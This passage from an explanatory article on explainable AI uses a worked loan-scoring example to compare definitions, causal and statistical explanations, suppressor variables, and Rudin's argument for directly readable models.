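# Explaining the Decisions of AI Systems

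## What it means to explain an AI decision

To explain an AI decision is to show which factors led a system to a particular output, in a form that a person can follow. The decision might be a refused loan or a suggested diagnosis, but researchers use the word loosely for almost any output, including the label on a photograph. Their field is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. In the 1980s, people were already building explanations into expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Interest then faded, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) attributes its return to ethical concerns and users' distrust of the systems.

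AI decisions became harder to explain when systems began to learn from data. People wrote the rules of an expert system themselves. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. A person can read the rule off a model with three parameters, but not by going through billions of them one by one.

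Even an accurate model may need explaining. Models are usually scored by comparing their predictions with the correct answers, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that people ask for explanations when those scores leave out something they care about. For instance, a hiring model should pick productive employees, but it should also be lawful and fair, and nobody knows how to express lawfulness and fairness as a number to maximise.

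### A loan model and one refusal

Suppose a bank uses a model with three features, a feature being one input to a model: the applicant's income, the applicant's savings and the wealth of the applicant's postcode. Each is a number of standard deviations from the average. An income of 0 is average, and an income of −1 is below average by about the typical spread between people. The model computes

score = 2 × income + 1 × savings

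and the bank approves every score of 0 or more. The bank keeps the postcode on file, but the formula gives it no weight. One applicant comes out like this:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Weight | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Savings | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Postcode wealth | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −2.5 |

The score is below 0, so the bank refuses the loan.

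This tiny model resembles ones used in practice. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted features, and Lipton notes that the company gave interpretability as a reason. Because the model is so small, anyone can see how it reached its decision. Low income contributed most to the refusal, low savings contributed a little and postcode contributed nothing. If a method gives a different account of this refusal, either it is wrong or it addresses a different question.

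### Explainability and the words around it

The 2022 AI vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, adopted that wording and added that explainability concerns why a system made a decision and does not imply that the decision was the best one. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

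The second wording is stricter. A bank could arguably meet the first by printing "income, savings" on every refusal letter, but to meet the second it would have to know who reads the letter and whether that reader now understands. The second wording is also broader in one respect, because a note to the definition allows for people working out the reasons themselves, without a separate explanation. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith had already gone further in 2021, in a definition that arc42, a reference site on software quality, reproduces. They call a system explainable only with respect to a particular aspect of it, for a particular addressee, in a particular context, so the claim "our model is explainable" is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

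"Interpretability" is the most troublesome term. Miller treats it as a synonym for explainability and defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. NIST, the American standards agency, separates the two in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023). For the loan model, the weighted sum would belong to explainability, and what a lending officer can learn about this applicant from a score of −2.5 would belong to interpretability. NIST is now revising the framework, so the distinction may not last. ISO/IEC concede that the field's terms are inconsistent and use "explainability" as an umbrella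 term for all of them.

Lipton thought the confusion was about concepts as well as labels. Researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he found that their reasons and criteria reflected several distinct ideas. He proposed that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should first define the term and then show that the model meets the definition. Ten years later, Karimi (2026) finds in *Position* that researchers still have no consensus on how to achieve explainability, though they agree that none exists.

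A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft of the same specification defines transparency as communicating appropriate information about a system to its stakeholders, such as its limitations, data sources and design choices. ISO (2025) is a separate standard on transparency. A bank could publish all of this information without telling the applicant why it refused her. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean understanding the mechanism by which a model works, so anyone reading both standards and research papers has to check which meaning is intended.

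A justification gives grounds for a decision, whether or not those grounds produced it. Suppose the bank's records show that borrowers from the applicant's postcode often fail to repay. A lending officer could cite those records to defend the refusal, perhaps soundly, but they would not explain it, because the model gives postcode no weight. Miller separates justification from explanation in this way. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which need only be sufficient grounds for it, but counts a clear statement of either one as an explanation. That is an unfortunate choice for anyone in the applicant's position, because she could not tell from the word "explanation" whether she was reading what the model had computed or what the bank could say in defence of the refusal.

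### Whether an explanation has to be true

Four researchers can use the word "explanation" and disagree about whether a false one counts. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, deal with this by splitting the requirement into parts:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand what it supplies.
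- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality. A letter that wrongly attributed the refusal to the applicant's postcode would satisfy it, and would also satisfy the second if she understood the letter. Only the third principle rules the letter out. The fourth has no counterpart in the ISO/IEC definitions. Phillips and colleagues illustrate it with a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should reply that it found no bird. The loan model has no such safeguard, so if it received a company's accounts in place of a person's income, it would still return a score.

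An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. If the refused applicant would have repaid every instalment, the refusal was a mistake, but "your income and savings were too low for our formula" is still an accurate explanation of it. She needs an accurate explanation most when the decision is wrong, because she cannot point to the error without knowing what the model relied on.

Researchers usually call this third property faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. An explanation can easily be persuasive without being faithful. Because the applicant knows that she lives in a poor area, she may find the false explanation "your postcode counted against you" more believable than the true one, a line of arithmetic about standard deviations. Miller writes that if the purpose of an explanation is to win trust, convincing people that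 the decision was correct could sometimes matter more than conveying the real cause. He allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better where it leads people to act well. He also recognises a conflict, since the explainer then wants trust while the listener wants to understand. When a bank is explaining a decision to someone it turned down, it is hard to see why the bank's goal should prevail.

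Lipton likewise worried that developers who tune explanations until users are satisfied may end up, on purpose or by accident, with "misleading but plausible explanations". As an example of people already doing this, he points to reports that admissions officers credited their choices to qualities like leadership or originality when those words covered for racial or gender discrimination. He also describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game while another learned to imitate human players' commentary. The commentary could sound right even if it didn't describe why the first model chose a move.

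An explanation can predict a system's decisions and still misstate their cause. The ISO/IEC draft has a measure called behavioural accuracy, which is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the decisions the system made. Suppose the bank's model scored applicants on income and savings, and these happened to divide them by postcode, so that it refused everyone from poor postcodes and approved everyone else. The explanation "The model refuses people from poor postcodes" would have perfect behavioural accuracy, but it would be wrong about how the model decides. An applicant who moved house because of it would get the same score as before.

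### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single output or a small group of outputs. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. For the loan model, the global explanation is the formula and the cut-off at 0, which show that postcode never affects a decision. The table above is a local explanation of one refusal.

It is risky to treat an explanation of one decision as an explanation of the whole model. Suppose a second applicant has an income of +1 and savings of −3. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the bank refuses this loan too, but this time income raised the score and savings lowered it. Someone who had seen only the first refusal would guess wrongly about the second. The risk grows as models become more complex. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image to which a model's output is most sensitive. Changing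 a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Explanations also differ in their source. A directly readable model, such as the loan formula, is simple enough that its own rules or weights serve as the explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. According to Phillips and colleagues, many such methods only need to send the model chosen inputs and record its outputs. A bank can therefore use them on a model bought from a supplier who will not disclose how it works. However, the resulting explanation is an estimate, which can be wrong in ways that the model's own weights cannot.

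Whether people can read a model depends on more than its type. Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, since a weighted sum with thousands of terms may be harder to understand than a small neural network. His strictest test is whether a person could work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. A person could do this for the loan model in a few seconds. Human decisions don't meet the test, he points out, because nobody can trace the steps by which a brain reached them. The explanations people give one another are always post hoc, and may come from a different process than the one that made the decision.

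### Who is asking

Miller reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. His main finding was that when people ask why something happened, they are implicitly asking why it happened rather than something else. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. "Because she was hot" is a good answer only to the first question.

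The refused applicant could have at least three comparisons in mind. She may wonder why the bank refused her instead of approving her. The answer is that her income lowered her score by 2 points and her savings lowered it by another 0.5. She may wonder why she was refused when her neighbour, who has the same postcode value, an income of −0.5 and savings of 1, scored exactly 0 and got the loan. Income accounts for 1 point of the gap between them and savings for 1.5, so savings are now the larger part of the answer. Or she may wonder why the bank refused her this year after approving her last year, when her savings were the same and her income was +0.5. In that case the answer is her income alone. All three answers are true, but each would be a poor reply to the other two questions.

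Miller also found that people rarely want every cause, and settle for one or two that seem relevant to them. Explanation is social, too, because a good explainer fits the account to what the listener already believes. These findings come mostly from people explaining events and behaviour to other people, so applying them to software requires an argument. Still, they make it clear why one explanation will not serve everybody.

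Developers mostly ask about the model as a whole, such as whether postcode affects anyone's score or whether the training data contained something it should not have. They can use long, technical explanations and want them to reveal bugs, even embarrassing ones.

A doctor using a diagnostic system has a few minutes to decide whether to rely on its output for one patient. It may help her to see past cases that the model treats as similar, an approach Lipton compares to the way doctors cite case studies. It may also help her to learn that the scan is too blurred for a reliable reading. A list of the model's weights would probably not help. ISO/IEC also describe the user's interest as deciding how much to rely on the system.

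The applicant is in a third position because she neither chose the system nor operates it. She wants to know why she was turned down, whether the bank had its facts right and what she could do about the rejection, and in some places she has a legal right to part of this information. Each question needs a different kind of answer. Telling her that income weighed most may answer the first, but she also needs to see the income figure the bank used to notice if it was wrong.

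In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its decisions, answering follow-up questions and asking its own. Language models have since made such conversations common. These models also make it easier to tailor an explanation to the listener, and therefore easier to produce one that is persuasive but unfaithful.

Anyone explaining an AI decision does best to begin by establishing who is asking, about which output, and compared with what. The question may be about statistical association, the effect of a change, or what would have happened otherwise, and the choice of method depends on which. The next step is to test the explanation against the model, for example by changing the inputs it names and seeing whether the output changes. In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) requires any explanation to be causal, suited to its purpose,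 and severely tested in this way. Tests with people come after that, such as asking them to predict the model's output on a new case. If a bank tested with people first, it could spend months refining an explanation that readers understand but that is false. The last step is to give the explanation to the person affected, in words she can use and with the figures she needs to check it.

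## Statistical and causal explanations of the same decision

The bank's formula gives postcode no weight. But people with high incomes tend to live in wealthy postcodes, so the applicant's postcode is still a clue to her income and therefore to her score. Suppose that among the bank's applicants, income and postcode wealth have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and that savings are independent of both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all three are normally distributed (bell-shaped). Whether the applicant's postcode had anything to do with her refusal depends on which of three questions she is asking.

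She may be asking what is associated with the output in the data. Applicants whose postcode value is −1 have an average income of −0.8 and average savings of 0, so their average score is 2 × (−0.8) + 0 = −1.6. Someone who knew only her postcode would expect a score of −1.6 and a refusal.

She may be asking how the model's output changes when someone sets an input to a different value. If a clerk changed the postcode on her form from −1 to +1 and ran the formula again, the score would still be −2.5.

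Or she may be asking what would happen if her circumstances actually changed. If she moved to a wealthier area, she might find better-paid work, and the bank would then enter a higher income into the formula. Moving might also make her more likely to repay, which is the outcome the bank cares about. Neither the formula nor the correlation shows whether moving would have these effects.

People can easily mistake an explanation of a model's output for a causal claim about the world. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article by a British research group that studies AI in healthcare, gives the example of a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis and an explanation tool that lists low blood pressure as the largest contributor. A clinician may conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure, but the tool has shown only that the model relied on the blood pressure reading.

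*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives a loan example in which mistaking a statistical explanation for a causal one leads to bad advice. A bank lends to anyone whose income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000, and customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, and a model trained on the bank's records could predict approval from the box alone. It would be absurd to tell an applicant to rent one. Savings of 45,001 would guarantee the loan, because five times that amount exceeds 225,000.

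### Structural causal models

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed the structural causal model, the usual tool for separating these questions. In Karimi's account, it has four parts: background factors, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model determines; an equation for each of those variables, which calculates it from its direct causes and a background factor; and a probability distribution over the background factors. Each equation represents causation in only one direction. If an equation calculates postcode from income, changing someone's income changes her postcode, but changing her postcode does not change her income.

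Here are two such models of the bank's applicants. In the sorting model, people choose where to live according to what they earn:

postcode = 0.8 × income + 0.6 × U

In the place model, where people live affects what they earn:

income = 0.8 × postcode + 0.6 × U

The background factor U stands for everything else that matters. It has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is independent of the other quantity on the right-hand side. Both models give a correlation of 0.8. If the variables are normally distributed, both models also produce the same distribution of data, so the bank could not tell which model was true even from ten million applications.

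Pearl writes an intervention with the do-operator. The expression do(postcode = −1) means deleting whatever normally determines postcode, putting −1 in its place and leaving every other equation as it was. That gives three kinds of query, and the two models agree on only one of them:

| Query | What it asks | Sorting model | Place model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Average score among applicants whose postcode is −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
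| Interventional | Average score if everyone's postcode were set to −1 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Counterfactual | This applicant's score if her postcode had been +1 | −2.5 | 0.7 |

The counterfactual query concerns one person, so it must use what the bank already knows about her. In the place model, her income of −1 and postcode of −1 imply a background factor of −1/3. If we keep that value and change her postcode to +1, her income becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With savings of −0.5, her score is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the bank approves the loan. In the sorting model, her income doesn't depend on her postcode, so her income and the bank's decision stay the same.

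One explainer could therefore tell her that she would have got the loan if she lived elsewhere, and another that it would have made no difference, even though both use models that fit the data perfectly. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) warns that two causal models consistent with the data can yield opposite explanations of the same AI model, each presented as certain.

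Whichever model is true, changing the figure on the form still has no effect. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain why in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where they separate a person's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. To predict the effect of setting an input, the only causal fact they need is that the inputs cause the output. They fix the chosen input and average the output over the ordinary distribution of the other inputs. For the loan, setting the postcode input to −1 leaves average income at 0 and the average score at 0. Averaging only over people who share that postcode would give −1.6 again. Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs, have two versions that differ in which of these averages they use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application.

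### What caused this particular output

The philosopher James Woodward holds that a successful explanation lets people answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" by showing how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. Beckers uses this idea to explain the part of the world that a model represents. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, applies it to the AI model itself. On his account, someone has causal understanding of an output if she correctly believes that certain inputs caused the model to give that output rather than another. Her understanding is partial if she identifies at least one cause, and full if she identifies all of them and wrongly names none. The refused applicant has partial understanding if she learns that her income counted against her, and full understanding if she learns that her savings did too. Her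 understanding would be worse if she also believed, wrongly, that her postcode was a cause.

This leaves open what makes an input a cause of one particular output. Pearl and Joseph Halpern, also a computer scientist, worked out definitions of what they call actual causality. The version in Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, has three conditions:

- The proposed cause and the outcome both happened.
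- With a different value for the cause, the outcome would not have happened. The test may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass the test.

Under this definition, the applicant's income counts as a cause because an income of 0.25 would have raised her score to exactly 0. Her savings also count, since savings of 2 would have done the same. Her postcode does not, because no value of it would change anything. If nobody's savings could exceed 1.5, her savings would no longer be a cause, although they would still have taken half a point off her score. Whether an input counts as a cause therefore depends on which alternative values are considered possible.

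The definition is most useful where an outcome has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the bank dropped its formula and refused anyone whose income or savings fell below 0. The applicant fails on both counts. Raising either one alone would not help her, so under the definition neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are. If the bank told her only about her income, she could spend a year raising it and then be refused over her savings.

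For an image classifier, the variables are pixels. Chockler and Halpern note that exact computation is infeasible for all but very small images, though approximations come very close for most inputs. ReX, a tool that uses this framework, looks for features of an image that are sufficient to cause the model's classification. CHAI demonstrates it on a model that detects a type of brain cancer. The model correctly reported cancer in one scan, but ReX found that the cause of this classification was the patient's eyeball, which obviously hadn't caused the tumour.

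Knowing the causes inside the model is also not enough for someone who plans to act on an explanation. In an example from Beckers, a bank customer's savings equal an initial deposit plus 30 per cent of income. A customer with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, and qualifies. The bank tells him that his income and deposit are enough. He concludes that he can spend 20,000 of his savings before applying, does so, and is refused. Beckers therefore requires an explanation to state which variables must not change for it to hold. A later section covers advice on how to get a different decision, which needs this kind of causal knowledge.

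### Suppressor variables

The applicant's postcode is associated with her score, although the formula does not use it. Conversely, a suppressor variable improves a model's predictions even though it has no association with the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) starts from a simple example. The target Y is either −1 or 1. One measurement, X1 = Y + N, mixes the target with noise, and another, X2 = N, contains only the noise. X2 alone predicts Y no better than a coin toss, and X1 alone is a noisy measure of Y. But X1 − X2 = Y + N − N = Y, so a model that subtracts X2 from X1 is always right.

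Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A model that knows a patient's age can correct for this rise, so age improves the prediction even though it is unrelated to the disease.

Take a case where Y = −1 and N = 0.7:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution to the output |
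|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| X2 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Total | | | −1 |

By this arithmetic, X2 contributed 70 per cent of the output. Yet Y is −1 in exactly half of all cases where X2 is 0.7. Changing the X2 input to 0 while leaving X1 alone moves the output from −1 to −0.3. If the noise itself changes in the world, both measurements change together and the output stays at −1.

Wilming and colleagues derived algebraically what popular explanation methods report in a slightly more general case, where the noise in the two features is correlated rather than identical. Most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance, including SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods that assign each feature a number for its share in an output. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found similar results in a benchmark. The few methods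 that gave the suppressor exactly zero importance all use statistics of the training data. The pattern method, for example, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which measures how the two vary together. Looking only at the top-ranked features would not solve the problem, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

The case is artificial, since it is linear and has only two features, and Wilming and colleagues accept that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly unrelated to the target. They add that when a suppressor is slightly related to the target, it isn't clear how much importance the suppressor should get. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the same problem in non-linear models.

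Haufe and colleagues argue that highlighting X2 misleads people. A doctor who sees age highlighted may reject a good model for relying on something irrelevant to the disease. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to gender may conclude that it favours one gender, when the model may be using gender to remove a gender-related distortion from another measure. They therefore propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature non-zero importance only if that feature is statistically associated with the target. Simple models have the same problem. The weights 1 and −1 are easy to read, but a reader who takes them as a guide to what predicts Y will still be wrong.

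Researchers on the other side think that a faithful account must report what the model uses. Janzing and colleagues want an attribution to reflect how the function depends on its inputs, and X1 − X2 depends on X2 as much as on X1. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) quotes SHAP's developers as preferring explanations that are true to the model for most applications, and points out that this preference is a value judgement about what an explanation is for.

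Suppose the instrument had mistakenly logged X2 as −0.7 instead of 0.7. The output would have been −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, and a classifier based on its sign would have returned 1 instead of −1. Anyone checking that decision needs to look at X2, and a method that gave X2 zero importance would direct them away from the error.

So reporting zero for X2 would be a poor remedy, at least to a person whose case is at issue. It would be better to report the −0.7 and explain that the model used X2 to remove noise from X1. Haufe and colleagues are right that this takes knowledge of the data as well as the model. The weights alone cannot show whether a feature carries information about the target or removes noise from another feature. Deleting a feature to see whether the model gets worse cannot show it either, since deleting a suppressor also makes the model worse.

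A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs the full list of features the model uses, including X2. A regulator looking for discrimination and a doctor looking for confounded features need to know why the model uses those features. According to Haufe and colleagues, no current method serves all three.

The same caution applies to the loan model. The applicant's savings took half a point off her score. That accurately describes the formula, but it isn't evidence that people with low savings are more likely to default.

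### Is every explanation question causal?

Karimi thinks researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the true causal model of the system in question, which would settle their disputes. He sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two are about the data (what explains its distribution, and what factors generate it), two are about the AI model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two are about a decision (why the model made it, and why it would have differed with a different input). He then offers two theorems.

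According to the sufficiency theorem, anyone with the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, assuming there are no causal cycles and no unmeasured common causes. The theorem is close to true by definition, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as the one that the true causal model gives. He denies that this makes it a tautology, arguing that statisticians have a similar ideal in the best possible classifier for a given problem, which they rarely have but can still try to approach. This is a reasonable defence of having an ideal, but it does not show that a person explaining a particular decision has to reach it.

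According to the necessity theorem, any model that differs from the true one, even in a single equation, will get at least one of the six questions wrong. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that the six questions are "separating", meaning that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of them.

The assumption is also stronger than it looks. Replacing + 0.6 × U with − 0.6 × U in the sorting model changes the equation but leaves every entry in the table of queries the same, because U is as likely to be positive as negative. The two versions give different answers only if the question "what factors generate the data?" is a request for the equations themselves, and in that case the question already assumes that the causal model is needed.

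A wrong causal model gives a wrong answer to at least one question, but that may not be the question someone explaining a decision has to answer. The sorting model and the place model cannot both be true, yet both correctly imply that the postcode figure on the form has no effect on the score. An applicant who wants to know why the formula refused her therefore does not need a theory of housing and wages.

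Karimi is right that her question is causal, since she wants to know what the inputs did. But the causal model needed to answer it is the bank's own formula, which the bank can read. Karimi himself distinguishes the causal model of the world from that of the AI model. He counts tracing a neural network's internal computation as a successful example of finding the AI model's exact causal model, though a large network then needs a simplified causal account that people can follow. Beckers classes feature attribution as purely associational and thinks it suits questions about the model's own behaviour. He and Karimi agree that anyone who wants to act on an explanation needs a causal model of the world.

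Such a model is very hard to get. Methods that infer causal structure from data generally have to assume no hidden common causes, and the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Even with unlimited data, they often leave several models that fit equally well, as the sorting and place models do. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) write in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* that structural causal models are almost never identifiable from data.

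Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, measured how much this matters. They generated random causal models, 500 for each of eight kinds of data, so they knew the true effect of intervening on every feature. They compared these effects with the estimates of methods given only a table of observations. One method, LiNGAM, assumes linear relationships and noise that is not normally distributed. When both assumptions held, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.97 or more. The correlation fell to 0.39 when the noise was normal and to 0.31 when a small neural network generated the data.

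SHAP was not designed for this question, and its scores had correlations of only 0.34 to 0.64 with the true effects. The plain correlation between each feature and the outcome did at least as well in every setting. SHAP can miss a cause that works entirely through another feature, as postcode does in the place model. The new method, FADO, a neural network that Flaxman and colleagues trained on simulated tables with known answers, reached correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects. That is a large improvement, though FADO had trained on simulated data much like the test data.

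FADO had more difficulty with real outcomes. Flaxman and colleagues used a marketing experiment in which a company e-mailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. They added a decoy column, a noisy copy of the outcome that could not have affected anyone's behaviour. FADO estimated a large effect for the decoy, +1.03 standard deviations of the outcome, and an effect of −0.01 for the e-mail, which was too low. Across 124 other randomised trials without decoys, its estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects.

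*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) concludes that associational attributions can at best suggest hypotheses, and that stronger claims need evidence about causal structure. This seems right for claims about the world, but it is too sweeping for claims about a model, because anyone who can run the model can change an input and see what happens. Karimi's own answer to the difficulty is to work with partial causal models and improve them. He argues that a change in conditions usually alters only one mechanism. For example, if rising rents changed which people lived in which postcodes, the equation for postcode would change but the bank's formula would not.

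### When a statistical answer is enough

Karimi concedes that correlation-based explanations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the bank in the loan model turns down more people from poor areas. The formula would not help her, since postcode has a weight of 0. But under the assumptions above, the bank refuses about 85 per cent of applicants whose postcode value is −1 and about 15 per cent of those whose value is +1. She can see that gap without a causal model, but would need one to work out where it came from.

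A statistical explanation can also be better for finding faults. In the marketing experiment, a model trained on the table with the decoy predicted visits almost perfectly, and SHAP ranked the decoy as the most important feature. That ranking is wrong as an account of what makes customers visit a website, but it helps a developer see why the model looks too good to be true.

Observations also have the advantage of coming from real cases. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) builds its explanations from observation alone, partly because tools that alter a model's inputs can create combinations unlike anything in the training data, where the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. The clerk created an unusual combination by changing the applicant's postcode to +1 and leaving her income at −1, since only about one in 700 applicants from such a postcode would have an income that low. The bank's formula is simple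 enough for this not to matter, but a complex model might have had no one like her in its training data.

A statistical answer is not enough when the bank gives it as the reason for a decision, or when somebody acts on it. The bank can tell a regulator that applicants from postcodes like hers score −1.6 on average, but for the applicant that figure would at best justify her refusal, not explain it. The bank also should not advise her to move unless it has evidence that where people live affects what they earn.

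## Using a model that people can read directly

Before choosing a way to explain a model, a developer should check whether it needs a separate explanation. The bank's formula doesn't, because its weights are the explanation. They also show how the features trade off. For example, an applicant with an income of −1 needs savings of 2 to make up for it.

### Scores, trees and sums of curves

A points-based score is a weighted sum whose weights are small whole numbers, so people can work it out by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example with five terms that estimates whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9 per cent, 0 means 26.9 per cent, 1 means 50 per cent, and so on up to 95.3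 per cent for a total of 4. Someone released at 45 with no prior arrests therefore has an estimated risk of 11.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for someone released at 22 with the same record. Anyone can see that this difference is due entirely to age, and can object to that.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. The earlier rule, under which the bank refuses everyone whose income or savings fall below 0, can be written as a tree. The first question is whether income is at least 0. If not, the bank refuses. If so, the second question is whether savings are at least 0. The refused applicant's path ends at the first question, and "your income was below 0" accurately describes that path. But she would also have failed the second question, which she can only learn by looking at the whole tree.

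Decision trees suit rules with cut-offs. They work poorly for the bank's actual formula, in which savings can make up for a lower income, because each question in a tree usually concerns one feature. A tree could only approximate that trade-off, and would need many questions to do so.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

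Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that shows how many points a feature adds at each of its values. The function g puts the prediction on a scale where the points can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes, the scale is usually the logarithm of the odds. The bank's formula is a GAM whose curves are straight lines. If the lines could bend, the bank could let extra income count for less once income was high. To explain a decision, a person looks up each of the applicant's values on its curve and adds the results.

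Some GAMs also have terms for pairs of features, which people can draw as contour maps. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) uses a model made only of such terms to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For one passenger, the constant was −0.010 and the three terms were 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The total is about −1.92, a predicted 13 per cent chance of survival, and the passenger died. Nearly all of the total comes from the term for age and class, which lowers the score of adults in third class.

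### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use models like these for high-stakes decisions, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. She reasons that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would itself be a readable model that could replace it. Any explanation of an opaque model must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people it covers, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

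This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model by imitating it with a simpler one, but an explanation of a single decision can still be accurate. For example, "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a model with a million parameters, and the bank can check it by running the model again with the lower debt.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so it could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it. In the same way, postcode could help to predict the output of the bank's formula even if the formula never used it.

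COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors. If clerks enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. For comparison, Rudin shows a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
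3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS. That reflects badly on COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about the strongest opaque models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a learning algorithm. Rudin thinks people could read COMPAS if the company published it.

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

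share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in general, but CORELS finished it for the Florida data in under a minute. Older tree methods choose one question at a time and may use 200 conditions when 5 would be enough, so their poor results are weak evidence against simple models.

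*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Methods that explicitly optimise for small models took much longer to train. For classification, there was no stable ranking of the methods, so a developer has to try several.

### Many models fit the same data

It may seem surprising that three rules could match anything complicated. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains it with an effect that the statistician Leo Breiman named after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For many datasets, many different models have about the same error. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives the formal definition. If f* is the best model in some family and L is the expected error, the Rashomon set contains every model f in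 the family for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where θ is a small tolerance.

Suppose an analyst at the bank proposes a second formula:

score = 1.5 × income + 0.5 × postcode wealth + 1 × savings

Under the earlier assumptions about applicants, the two formulas give the same decision about 95.5 per cent of the time. If repayment depends on the original score plus so much luck that the bank's formula predicts it correctly for 66.7 per cent of applicants, the new formula would be right for 66.5 per cent. The bank would need tens of thousands of repayment records to tell which was better.

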